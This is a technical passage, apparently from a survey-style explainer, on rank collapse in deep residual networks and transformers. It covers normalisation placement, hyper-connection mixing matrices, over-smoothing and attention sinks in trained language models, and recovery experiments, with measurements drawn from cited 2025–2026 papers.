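If each block multiplies its branch, with Jacobian J, by β before adding it to the input, the Jacobian of L blocks is the product

(I + βJ_L) … (I + βJ₂)(I + βJ₁)

The branch loses effective rank because its matrices stretch some directions more than others and because ReLU zeroes about half of its hidden units. Everett showed this loss in a 48-block network of width 256 by placing a skip connection around every fourth block instead of every block. The effective rank of the Jacobian fell across each group of four blocks and jumped back up at the skip connection.

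For example, suppose the four blocks together have a Jacobian with entries 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Its effective rank is 1.36 out of a possible 2. Adding the identity changes the entries to 2 and 1.1 and raises the effective rank to 1.92. The skip path raises the rank by carrying a complete copy of the input around the four blocks, not by restoring anything lost inside them. The measurement inside the group did not include that copy.

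At β = 1, each skip connection restores only part of the lost rank, so the rank after each one falls with depth. At β = 1/√L, each restores nearly all of the lost rank. This scaling also keeps tokens distinct in attention networks.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

The branch-to-skip ratio is the norm of βJ divided by the norm of I, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the activations have a mean square of one, the ratio is β/√2, or 0.71 for β = 1, for a branch with two matrices, ReLU between them and standard initial weights, whose variance is one over the number of inputs. The factor 1/√2 appears because ReLU removes half of the squared norm. Multiplying the initial weights by α multiplies the ratio by α², because the branch contains two matrices.

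In pre-norm, the branch first divides its input by the root mean square of the activations on the skip path, which also divides the branch's Jacobian by that number. The activations grow with depth because each block adds a vector with a mean square of about ½, nearly perpendicular to what is already there. Before block ℓ their mean square is therefore 1 + (ℓ − 1)/2, and the ratio in that block is

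√½ / √(1 + (ℓ − 1)/2) = 1/√(ℓ + 1)

Everett measured a growth of 0.51 per block, close to the predicted ½.

Post-norm rescales the activations to a mean square of one after every block, so the ratio stays at 0.71 and every block further reduces the Jacobian's rank. In pre-norm, each block reduces it by less than the one before, and the rank roughly levels off.

The table uses these formulas with β = α = 1. The last two columns show the norm of the sum of all branch Jacobians, divided by the norm of the identity. The branches of an untrained network are independent, so their squared norms add.

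| Blocks | Ratio in last block, pre-norm | Ratio in last block, post-norm | Sum of branches, pre-norm | Sum of branches, post-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 13.9 |

At 384 blocks, Everett measured 2.4 for pre-norm and 14 for post-norm.

The same reasoning covers the roughly Lᵏ/k! paths that pass through k branches. These paths point in unrelated directions, so the norm of their sum grows with the square root of their number, and each further branch on a path contributes a factor of √L times the ratio. Everett therefore expected the rank to depend on depth only through βα²√L, and the measurements agree. If the depth quadruples, βα² has to halve to keep the rank the same, whereas it would have to fall to a quarter if the paths reinforced one another. The argument is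 a heuristic and does not give the shape of the curve relating rank to βα²√L. Everett measured that curve and found that it differs between pre-norm and post-norm.

Counting paths also shows that long chains of layers contribute little to a pre-norm network's Jacobian. With 48 blocks and β = 1, Everett found that paths through three branches have the largest combined norm. The same count for a post-norm network of that depth peaks at about 16 branches.

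### The directions that normalisation removes

A more obvious explanation for the collapse in post-norm is that a deep network might lose one direction after another, because every path from input to output runs through every normalisation. Stretching the input of RMSNorm does not change its output, so its Jacobian removes the direction of the input. LayerNorm's Jacobian also removes the all-ones direction. In pre-norm, the skip path bypasses the normalisations.

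Everett tested this by computing the Jacobian as if the divisor in RMSNorm were a constant. This leaves the activations unchanged, but the normalisation no longer removes any direction. The rank collapsed just as before, and the removed directions accounted for at most 0.4% of full rank. A ReLU network without any normalisation also lost rank as fast as post-norm. The Jacobian of a ReLU branch does not depend on the size of its input, so the ratio stays at 0.71 there too, however large the activations become.

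The loss of rank barely accumulates because each new projection lowers the exact rank only if the direction it removes lies entirely within the subspace left by the earlier ones. This is unlikely when the directions are unrelated. In a simulated product of 384 such projections, the effective rank never fell below 98% of the width. Post-norm's weakness is that it keeps the skip path from growing larger than the branches.

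### Rank and trainability

Everett then trained networks of 12 to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10 with four different scales of initial weights, taking the best result over a range of learning rates. Pre-norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained at every setting. Post-norm networks failed at large depths and large initial weights, in the same settings where their rank had collapsed. Accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing where the effective rank was 1 to 2% of the width (three to five directions out of 256).

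At standard initial weights, the best post-norm accuracy fell to 18% at 192 blocks and to chance at 384. The range of usable learning rates had already narrowed by 96 blocks, where the largest that worked was about thirty times smaller than at 12 blocks. With the initial weights halved, post-norm networks trained at every depth, though at 384 blocks they needed a learning rate of 0.00003.

This is good evidence that Jacobian rank at initialisation predicts failure, but weaker evidence that it causes it. Depth and weight scale also change how much each weight update affects the output, which would by itself narrow the range of usable learning rates. CIFAR-10 is also easy enough for a shallow network, so the test shows whether a network trains, not whether it benefits from depth.

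Language models fail in a similar order. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers with the same learning rate. Post-norm models diverged at 192 layers and above, while pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512.

### Why feedforward branches have two matrices

Everett found that putting a skip connection around every single matrix also collapses the activations, but through a different mechanism, a shared mean that grows from layer to layer.

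A branch with one matrix adds the output of ReLU directly to the skip path. That output is never negative, so averaged over inputs it always has a component along the all-ones direction, whatever the weights. The share of the squared output that lies along this direction is

c = (mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²)

where σ is the activation function applied to standard normal numbers. For ReLU the mean is 1/√(2π) and the mean square is ½, so c = 1/π, or 0.318. The average outputs of any two layers should have this cosine, and Everett measured 0.320. It is also the cosine that one ReLU layer gives two perpendicular inputs in a wide fully connected network, because in both cases all that the vectors share is their positive mean.

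The layers' average outputs point partly in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to depth, while the sum of parts that point in unrelated directions grows only as the square root of depth. Each layer adds to the shared direction, much as biases can dominate the activations of a fully connected network with small weights. This differs from power iteration, in which a matrix repeatedly amplifies one direction. After 512 layers of width 256, the activations for different inputs were almost parallel, with an effective rank of about 1% of the width.

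A second matrix after ReLU maps the all-ones direction to a different direction in each layer. The measured cosine between layers' averages then drops to 0.002, and the effective rank stays near half the width. An activation function with zero mean, such as tanh, also avoids the problem. Normalising the branch's input does not help, because ReLU creates a nonzero mean afterwards. Subtracting each output vector's mean works, but rescaling the branch's output has no effect on the rank.

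In the training experiments, networks without normalisation failed at about 50 layers if they had one matrix per branch and at about 100 if they had two. But activations also grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale in the one-matrix networks, which is enough to explain the difference without any effect of rank. Once pre-norm controlled the size of the activations, the two types of network reached accuracies within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000 layers, even though the one-matrix networks began with an effective rank of around two. Networks could therefore be trained on CIFAR-10 even when their activations had almost completely collapsed at the start, though the Jacobian need not collapse when the activations do.

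The first of the two matrices usually widens the vector too, typically fourfold. ReLU zeroes about half of the hidden units, so the hidden layer must be at least twice as wide as the input for the remaining units to span every input direction. At exactly twice the width, the layer shrinks some directions almost to zero. At four times, the first matrix and ReLU together stretch the strongest direction only 5.8 times as much as the weakest. The second matrix spreads the singular values again, so the branch still stretches some directions more than others, but its effective rank rises as the hidden layer widens.

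### Deep layers that change little

Pre-norm preserves rank by making the deep branches weak, but this also leaves the deep blocks close to the identity, so they compute little. As *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains, if each of L layers adds an unrelated vector of length one, the sum has a length of about √L, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it.

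Sun and colleagues proved in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) that deep pre-norm layers approach the identity. The theorem, as restated in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), assumes that the variance of the activations grows exponentially with depth. Weights of a fixed size cannot produce such growth, because each branch receives a normalised input. This bounds the length of the branch's output, so the length of the sum can grow at most in proportion to depth. Exponential growth would need ever larger weights in later layers, and these would also strengthen the later branches. However, the slower growth in an untrained network is already enough to shrink the ratio to 0.1 by block 99.

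Measurements on trained models support the conclusion better than the theorem does. Sun and colleagues found that they could remove many deep layers one at a time with little loss, and that the Jacobians of those layers were close to the identity. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* trained models of different depths and found that deeper models had less useful and more redundant layers. Everett checked two versions of GPT-2 on one prompt and found that the ratio also declines with depth after training. The activations grew faster than at initialisation, mostly in the last blocks. The branches had also become weakly correlated, with an average cosine of 0.15 to 0.18, which made their sum about twice as large as it would be if they were independent.

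Removing one layer at a time can mislead about how much the deep layers matter, because many small changes can add up to a large one. A model may tolerate the loss of any single deep layer and still need most of them together.

One remedy from Sun and colleagues is LayerNorm Scaling, which, as *IMU-1* (2026) describes it, multiplies the normalisation output in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) credits it with limiting activation growth and so improving the contribution of later layers. At initialisation, however, it lowers the branch-to-skip ratio. In the ReLU network above, the ratio in block 48 would fall from 0.14 to 0.06, because the scaling weakens the branch by more than it shrinks the skip path. Any benefit must therefore arise during training, when unscaled activations would grow much faster.

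Another remedy is to start with a shallow model and add layers during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that the later layers of such models still contributed features needed for the final prediction, and that the models mostly scored higher on measures of how much depth they use.

Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, normalise the skip path every eight layers and add the output of an earlier block back in. Normalisation alone would bring back some of post-norm's loss of rank, because it makes the next branches strong again relative to the skip path, but the re-added output gives earlier information a shorter route to later layers. With this combined step, their language models kept improving up to 128 layers at a fixed width, and they report that very deep networks did not train properly without it.

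### Several skip paths in parallel

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single skip path with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes its branch once at the normal width, and writes the result back to each stream with its own weight. It also mixes the streams with a small learned matrix H. If the rows of X are the streams, a layer computes

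X′ = HX + w · branch(rX)

where r holds the reading weights and w the writing weights. An ordinary skip connection passes its input on unchanged, but here the input reaches the last layer multiplied by H_L … H₂H₁. Depth again means a product of matrices, this time on the skip path itself.

The product of unrestricted matrices can grow out of control. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that its largest row and column sums reached about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their manifold-constrained version makes every H doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. Products of such matrices are also doubly stochastic, so they cannot amplify the streams. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, and the largest sum was about 1.6.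 The final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary skip connection. DeepSeek uses this design in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

The constraint prevents explosion but not rank collapse. A doubly stochastic matrix averages the streams as an attention matrix averages tokens, and streams that are already equal stay equal. With two streams and the mixing matrix

[[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]

the eigenvalues are 1 for the average of the streams and 0.8 for their difference. If every layer uses this matrix, the difference shrinks to about 0.0001 of its original size after 40 layers. This is power iteration in its exact form.

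The consequences are milder than in a network without skip connections. Because the columns sum to one, mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so at worst mixing alone reduces them to a single ordinary skip path. Branches can also add new differences by giving the streams different weights. If each layer added an unrelated difference of size one, the total difference would settle at 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7. But a difference added ten layers earlier would have shrunk to 11% of its original size, so the streams would differ mainly in what recent layers added.

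*cmHC* (2026) replaces each mixing matrix H with cH + (1 − c)U, where U averages all streams equally and c is below one. It proves that differences carried along the skip path are then multiplied by at most c at each step, whatever H is. This change was meant to force more mixing, because learned matrices tend to stay close to the identity or to another matrix that only reorders the streams. In small language models trained with 48 mixing steps, more mixing usually made the models worse. The middle column of the table gives the largest share of an initial difference that the bound allows to survive.

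| Skip path | Surviving difference, at most | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | no second stream | 3.244 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1 | 3.191 |
| Four streams, learned mixing | 1 | 3.195 |
| c = 0.96 in the first two steps | 0.92 | 3.190 |
| c = 0.96 in every step | 0.14 | 3.203 |
| c = 0.8 in every step | 0.00002 | 3.212 |
| c = 0.6 in every step | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.217 |

The losses are averages of three runs, which varied by up to about 0.003. *cmHC* recommends the version that forces mixing only in the first two steps, but at this depth its advantage over four streams that never mix is too small to distinguish from noise. Strong mixing in every step lost about half of the gain from the extra streams. It still did better than one stream, probably because the branches kept adding new differences.

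*oHC* (2026) instead makes the mixing matrices orthogonal. Mixing then preserves the combined size of the differences and the average, as orthogonal weights do in a linear network.

### What a trained model mixes

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the constrained design in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. Each layer mixes the streams twice, once around attention and once around the feedforward part. In layers 0 to 21, the mixing matrices differed from the identity by an average of 0.046 per entry, so a stream took about 9% of its content from the others each time they were mixed. In layers 22 to 42, the average difference was 0.009 per entry, or about 2% of a stream's content.

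If that mixing were spread evenly over streams and steps, the early layers together would shrink a difference between streams to about 0.3% of its size, and the late layers only to about a third. The streams nevertheless stayed distinct, with an average cosine of 0.40 between them from layer 1 on. They start as identical copies, so their differences all come from what the layers write. A typical layer read from and wrote to about two of the four streams, and the dominant stream changed with depth.

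To test whether the mixing matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, without retraining. This raised perplexity by 1.9% in layers 22 to 42, with no change in the average score on six benchmarks, and by 41% in layers 0 to 21. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so those layers apply nearly the same mixing to every token. The 41% increase measures how much this model relies on its early mixing, but a model trained without mixing could have learned to write to the right streams directly. The results for small models in *cmHC* suggest that such a model would perform almost as well.

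Xie and colleagues reported that the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. They measured this on the unrestricted version, with equal reading and writing weights. If the streams start as identical copies, a doubly stochastic matrix with equal weights would keep them identical, and the extra streams would do nothing. The result therefore does not carry over to the constrained version.

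Smaller models can use their streams even less. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* found that the mixing matrices often stayed close to the identity and that one stream came to carry most of the signal. Starting the streams from different values reduced this dominance and improved performance. Power iteration does not explain this underuse, because matrices near the identity hardly average the streams.

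Some newer models have dropped the mixing matrix. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams but fixes the matrix to the identity. In *gated residuals*, Raschka describes a similar choice in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where learned modules read from and write to four streams but no separate matrix mixes them. Without mixing, each stream is an ordinary skip path, and the power-iteration argument no longer applies to it.

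### Selecting among earlier layers

A layer can also access earlier outputs directly instead of receiving them as a running sum. Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections* presents DeepCrossAttention, which combines the outputs of previous layers using learned weights and attention across depth. It aims to keep early information from being diluted as later layers add to the sum. Google Research reports that models reach the same quality up to three times faster with very few extra parameters. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines Block Attention Residuals, which similarly use a softmax over the outputs of earlier parts of the network.

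Such a design gives every layer a short path to every earlier one, with a learned weight on each path. A layer that puts most of its weight on one early output receives it almost undiluted, even if many layers lie between them. If the weights were nearly uniform, successive layers would receive similar averages, and each new output would make up a smaller share of the average as depth increased, much as in pre-norm. The speed-up that Google Research reports does not show which of these happens, because it is a measure of training efficiency, not of the rank of the activations or the Jacobian.

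## Rank collapse during the training of language models

Most theory of rank collapse describes networks with random weights, but training can also cause or reverse a collapse. In small language models with almost no skip connection, a collapse can last for thousands of training steps. In full-size models that keep their skip connections, token representations often become more similar with depth but seldom become identical, and some measurements that look like collapse have another cause.

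### A collapse produced on purpose

Hofmann and Mäder trained small language models and then weakened the skip connections until the tokens collapsed. The models were pre-norm transformers with a causal mask, 12 or 24 layers deep and 128 wide, with 9 to 11 million parameters. Each layer multiplied the skip path by a factor α before adding the attention output, and again before adding the feedforward output. α stayed at 1 for the first 1,500 steps and then fell steadily to 0.02 by step 3,000.

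The measure of collapse was the stable rank of the last layer's centred tokens, which was nearly 8 in healthy networks. A network counted as collapsed when this rank fell below 1.5, and as recovered once it returned to half the healthy value. Networks collapsed only when the skip connection was almost gone. When α stopped at 0.03 instead of 0.02, every 12-layer network kept its rank.

The collapsed networks predicted text hardly better than a table of token frequencies, with a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats compared with 7.64 for the table. Their loss was 1.73 to 1.94 nats higher than that of healthy networks, and their attention had become almost uniform.

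Two of the ten networks recovered on their own within a few measurements. Hofmann and Mäder saved the other eight and trained copies of each for 4,000 more steps under different treatments. Some copies had an extra loss term that penalised low rank. With Q = √(stable rank − 1), d for the width and s₀ for the healthy value of Q, the two main terms were

penalty = 1 − Q²/(d − 1)

hinge = max(0, s₀ − Q)

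The penalty's gradient is proportional to Q, so it shrinks as the rank approaches one, whereas the hinge's gradient does not. A third loss term was the mean squared cosine between tokens. The copies with an added loss term all kept α at 0.02. In other copies, Hofmann and Mäder raised α instead of adding a loss term. They then repeated the experiment with ten new networks.

| Treatment | Recovered, first study | Recovered, replication |
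|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Penalty, at each of two strengths | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Hinge, at each of two strengths | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosine term | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| α raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| α set to 0.1 at once | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| α set to 0.3 at once | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| α set to 0.6 at once | 8 of 8 | not tested |

### Why the added loss terms failed

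The hinge did not fail because it was too weak. Its gradient over all the weights was about 9% as large as that of the ordinary training loss, and 31% as large at the higher strength. Increasing the strength to ten times its original value, with no limit on the size of the added gradient, still did not repair anything.

To separate the tokens again, attention must become selective, so the query and key weights must change. But the gradients for these weights vanish when the tokens are identical, as theory had already shown for untrained networks. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the gradient of the ordinary loss for these weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks.

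The hinge's gradient was large only near the input. In 12-layer networks, it was 0.34 on the first layer's attention weights but 0.0006 on the last layer's. Each layer's hinge can act only through the differences between tokens that remain in its input, and few were left by the later layers. By the end of training with the hinge, the stable rank was 8 to 9 in the first layer but 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle one. The hinge had restored some variety near the input, but the following layers removed it by averaging the tokens.

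*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes a similar blockage in post-norm networks. Attention makes the tokens similar before training starts, and the gradient that could separate them decays exponentially as it propagates back to the earlier layers.

The comparison between raising α and adding loss terms is confounded. Raising α lets gradients through, but it also carries the differences between tokens forward, so that attention no longer averages them away. The loss terms were tested with the cause of the collapse still in place. Adding the hinge term at α = 0.1, where fewer than half of the networks recovered on their own, would show whether such a term helps once gradients can pass.

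### What restoring the skip connection achieved

Setting α to 1 raised the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million before any weight had changed. The rank passed the recovery threshold immediately in only 4 of 18 networks, and the others needed further training.

A value of α high enough to maintain a network's rank was not always high enough to restore it after collapse. All the networks were healthy when α first fell to 0.1, but only 7 of 18 recovered when it was raised back to 0.1. Delay also reduced the chance of recovery. Of the ten 24-layer networks, eight recovered when α was raised to 0.3 immediately after collapse, but none did after 500 or more extra steps in the collapsed state. Hofmann and Mäder did not determine what changes during those steps.

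All 42 networks that regained their rank after the skip connection was restored still finished with a higher loss than a healthy network at the same step. The median gap was 0.44 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity about 55% higher. Part of the gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse.

Hofmann and Mäder do not rule out that loss terms can sometimes repair rank collapse, because their models were small and they could not produce a lasting collapse with the skip connection intact. They tried raising the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and multiplying the initial weights by 4, 8 or 16, but none of the 24 runs collapsed.

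A burst of high learning rate lowered the rank even with the skip connection intact, but gradients could still reach the query and key weights. Eight 24-layer networks were trained for 200 steps at 16 times the normal rate, and all eight later regained their rank without treatment. However, their final loss was 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained without the burst. At 32 times the normal rate, the rank rose afterwards but did not reach the threshold within 4,000 steps. The size of the query and key gradients did not predict recovery better than the increase in loss did.

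### Weights that lose rank before training fails

The weights can also lose rank. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied sudden gradient explosions in language models with skip connections. In a 24-layer model with 5 million parameters, the stable rank of the weight matrices in the first layers fell sharply around step 20,000, and the run failed near step 30,000.

At the same time, the Jacobians of neighbouring layers became more aligned. Alignment is the absolute cosine between the output direction that one layer amplifies most and the input direction that the next layer amplifies most. When alignment is high, successive layers amplify the same signal, and the product of their different Jacobians begins to resemble power iteration.

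When a weight matrix's Frobenius norm is fixed, a lower stable rank makes this amplification stronger, because the largest singular value equals the norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. For a matrix of norm 10, a fall in stable rank from 25 to 4 raises the largest singular value from 2 to 5.

Ren and colleagues combine the two effects in a theorem. If each of L layer Jacobians has a largest singular value of at least M, and neighbouring Jacobians have an alignment of at least a, then the largest singular value of their product is supposedly at least

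(aM)ᴸ/a

The theorem's bound is false in general, because the proof assumes that a product has the same top direction as the last matrix multiplied in. For example, let the first Jacobian have rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), the second be diagonal with entries 3 and 2.9, and the third have rows (2, −2) and (0, 0). Then M is 2.83 and a is 0.71, so the theorem says the product's largest singular value is at least 11.3, but it is 0.4. The bound holds when every Jacobian has rank one, and holds approximately when one singular value far exceeds the others. The Jacobians of the failing 5-million-parameter model may have been close to rank one, since its measured gradients followed the bound closely.

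The proposed remedy, also called MSign, periodically makes all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix equal without changing its norm. For example, singular values of 7 and 1 become 5 and 5, which raises the stable rank from 1.02 to 2. Ren and colleagues applied it every 100 steps while training four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training failed in all four, after roughly 2,000 to 50,000 steps, while the runs with MSign stayed stable. MSign slowed training by 5 to 7% in the three larger models.

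In the two smaller models, treating only the attention weights prevented failure, but treating only the feedforward weights did not. Treating both gave the lowest perplexity. Corrections as rare as every 10,000 steps still prevented failure, but corrections every 100,000 steps did not.

The runs show that changing the singular values can prevent these failures, but they don't show that low stable rank itself causes them. MSign also lowers the largest singular value, and a simple cap on that value might work as well. The two largest models failed when the learning rate peaked or soon after, so a lower rate might also have prevented their failures.

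### From the rank of weights to the rank of activations

A weight matrix of low stable rank can make tokens more alike. For example, the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. A diagonal weight matrix with entries 10 and 1, whose stable rank is 1.01, turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. With a skip connection, they become (11, 2) and (11, −2), with a cosine of 0.94. Dividing the weights by ten leaves their stable rank unchanged but lowers the cosine with a skip connection to 0.54. The effect on the activations therefore depends on the branch-to-skip ratio as well as the stable rank.

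One such layer does not cause a collapse, because the next layer may amplify the other coordinate and undo the effect. But if the layers are aligned, each one amplifies the same direction, and the activations approach rank one, much as in power iteration.

Activations can also collapse when the weights have full stable rank. Uniform attention makes tokens identical even if the value matrices are orthogonal. The near-uniform attention in Hofmann and Mäder's networks is enough to explain the collapse of their activations without any loss of rank in the weights.

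Ren and colleagues also prove the reverse link, that low-rank activations produce low-rank gradients for the attention weights, as in fully connected networks. The resulting updates could lower the stable rank of the weights and complete a feedback loop. But the argument concerns the rank of the activations across a whole batch, which can be as high as the number of texts even if the tokens within each text have merged. Ren and colleagues did not report the rank of the activations, so their experiments do not test the loop.

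### Do trained transformers over-smooth?

Many papers report that token similarity rises with depth in trained transformers. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner argue in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* that this rise is not inevitable. They measured cosine similarity, effective rank and the size of the differences between tokens relative to the tokens' average.

In four image transformers trained on ImageNet, all three measures moved towards collapse with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the tokens became more distinct with depth. In a BERT-type language model, the tokens alternated between becoming more and less alike.

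The theory assumes that every layer has the same attention matrix and the same weights, so power iteration applies exactly. As in linear graph networks with a skip connection, the weights then help determine which pattern across the tokens dominates. If all the eigenvalues of the combined value and output weights are positive, the tokens become identical. If they all lie between −1 and 0, the differences between tokens dominate.

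But usually only one pattern remains, as in those graph networks. According to the theory, rank collapse is therefore the usual outcome at infinite depth, though over-smoothing is not inevitable.

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that tokens converged to a common direction even with skip connections in two trained language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B. The tests extended the models' depth by feeding the last layer's output back into the first. The prompts were 100 sequences of 200 random tokens, and the models ran far beyond the depth they were trained for, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

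*Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) compares single attention layers, without the feedforward part, to steps of power iteration. In each layer, the tokens tend to tilt towards the dominant eigenvector of a matrix built from the value and output weights, or towards its negative. This matrix differs between layers, so the tilts need not accumulate in one direction.

### Similarity within a text and between texts

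High cosine similarity in a trained model often comes from a vector that all tokens share, whatever the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each entry in the vocabulary and compares these averages with their overall mean. In GPT-2, the length of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance between an entry's average and the overall mean was about 0.8 times that length in early and middle layers and 0.3 times at the last. In deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7.

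If the deviations from the mean are unrelated, a ratio of r gives an average cosine of about 1/(1 + r²). This formula gives a rise in average cosine from 0.61 to 0.92 for GPT-2, and a value of about 0.7 for the deeper layers of Gemma-2. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the raw similarity between image tokens was high in most layers, and that centring the tokens of each image removed this baseline similarity.

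Tokens within a text can become more similar as they take on a common context, without different texts becoming alike. Earlier work found rising similarity between tokens of the same prompt in Llama. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) instead compares the last tokens of different prompts. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it hardly changed with depth.

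*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that some tokens in GPT-2 Medium merge in direction, with a cosine similarity of 1 to one another, while other tokens remain distinct. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that in four larger models (Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B), the covariance between tokens generally rose with depth, and effective rank fell or stayed low in the deeper layers.

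### One very long token

A token matrix can be almost rank one even if its tokens point in very different directions. Suppose a text has 100 token vectors, all at right angles to each other. One has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The stable rank is 1.0001 and the effective rank is about 2, but the cosine between any two tokens is zero. Centring does not help, because the long token still dominates. Rescaling every token to the same length raises both ranks to 100.

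*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reported this situation in language models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the vector for the start-of-text token typically became hundreds or thousands of times longer than the other tokens' vectors. The entropy of the squared singular values, which is related to effective rank, fell at the same layers. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grew longer and the entropy rose again.

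To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feedforward layer's contribution to the marker in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Some other models built up the long token in several stages, and the researchers had to remove every stage to eliminate the effect.

The middle layers still held the content of the text. Simple classifiers trained on the activations usually worked best at 25 to 75% of the network's depth, where the entropy was lowest. The content remains usable because pre-norm rescales every token's vector before each branch, so the length of the marker's vector does not obscure the others.

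The long token may even protect the other tokens from being averaged together. In the middle layers, many attention heads put most of their weight on this marker, whose value vector is close to zero. These heads add almost nothing to the skip path, so they barely mix the other tokens.

### How rank changes over a training run

Effective rank also rises and falls during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it on saved versions of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used the last token of many different texts, so they measured variety between texts. Effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again while the models kept improving at answering questions.

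Hofmann and Mäder saw an early dip in rank within texts too. In 24 of their 26 healthy control runs, the stable rank fell below 1.5 during the first 160 steps, and all the runs had recovered by step 550. A low rank early in training is therefore not a reliable warning of failure.

Further training on narrower tasks can lower the rank again. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank fell mostly in the middle and late layers during successive rounds of such training. Scores on the target task improved, but the models became harder to adapt to new tasks. The decline depended on the training objective, so depth alone does not explain it.

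*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that collapse can help or hurt, depending on whether the resulting arrangement of tokens suits the task. Weak directions can still matter. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from the activations of OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966, but it fell to 0.155 when they kept only those ten.

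## Transformers trained without skip connections

A transformer can keep its tokens distinct without skip connections if its attention matrices mix the tokens very little at the start of training. Researchers have trained such networks with up to 108 blocks, though they usually take longer to train or are less accurate. Other experiments suggest that ordinary skip connections can preserve too much, and that losing some rank helps a network learn useful features.

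### Attention matrices that nearly cancel

He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, trained the first deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalisation. If such a network has no feedforward layers and its value weights are orthogonal, the angles between tokens depend only on the product of the attention matrices. The tokens collapse if one singular value of that product becomes much larger than the others.

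If every attention matrix were the identity, all the singular values would be one. But softmax outputs the identity only when the scores are so extreme that small changes to the query and key weights no longer affect the output, so attention cannot learn. He et al. instead choose how similar the tokens should be after each layer, then calculate the attention matrices that produce those similarities.

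For example, suppose two perpendicular tokens should have a cosine of 0.5 after one layer and 0.8 after two. With a causal mask, the first matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and the second has rows (1, 0) and (0.45, 0.69). Their product has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and its larger singular value is three times the smaller. A deeper network can spread the same change over more layers, with each matrix closer to the identity, but the final ratio of singular values is still three.

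The rows of these matrices don't sum to one, so each layer multiplies each token's attention output by a fixed number. This removes the dominant eigenvector that ordinary attention matrices share. He and colleagues initialize the query weights to zero and add a fixed bias to the attention scores, which gives the right attention weights at the start. Training can then change the attention weights.

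Two of the methods differ in the pattern of similarity they produce between tokens. In the uniform pattern, every pair of tokens ends with a cosine of 0.8. In the exponential pattern, the cosine is exp(−0.005k) for tokens k positions apart, so nearby tokens are more alike than distant ones. A third method starts with identity attention and gradually mixes in ordinary attention, which amounts to a skip connection inside the attention layer.

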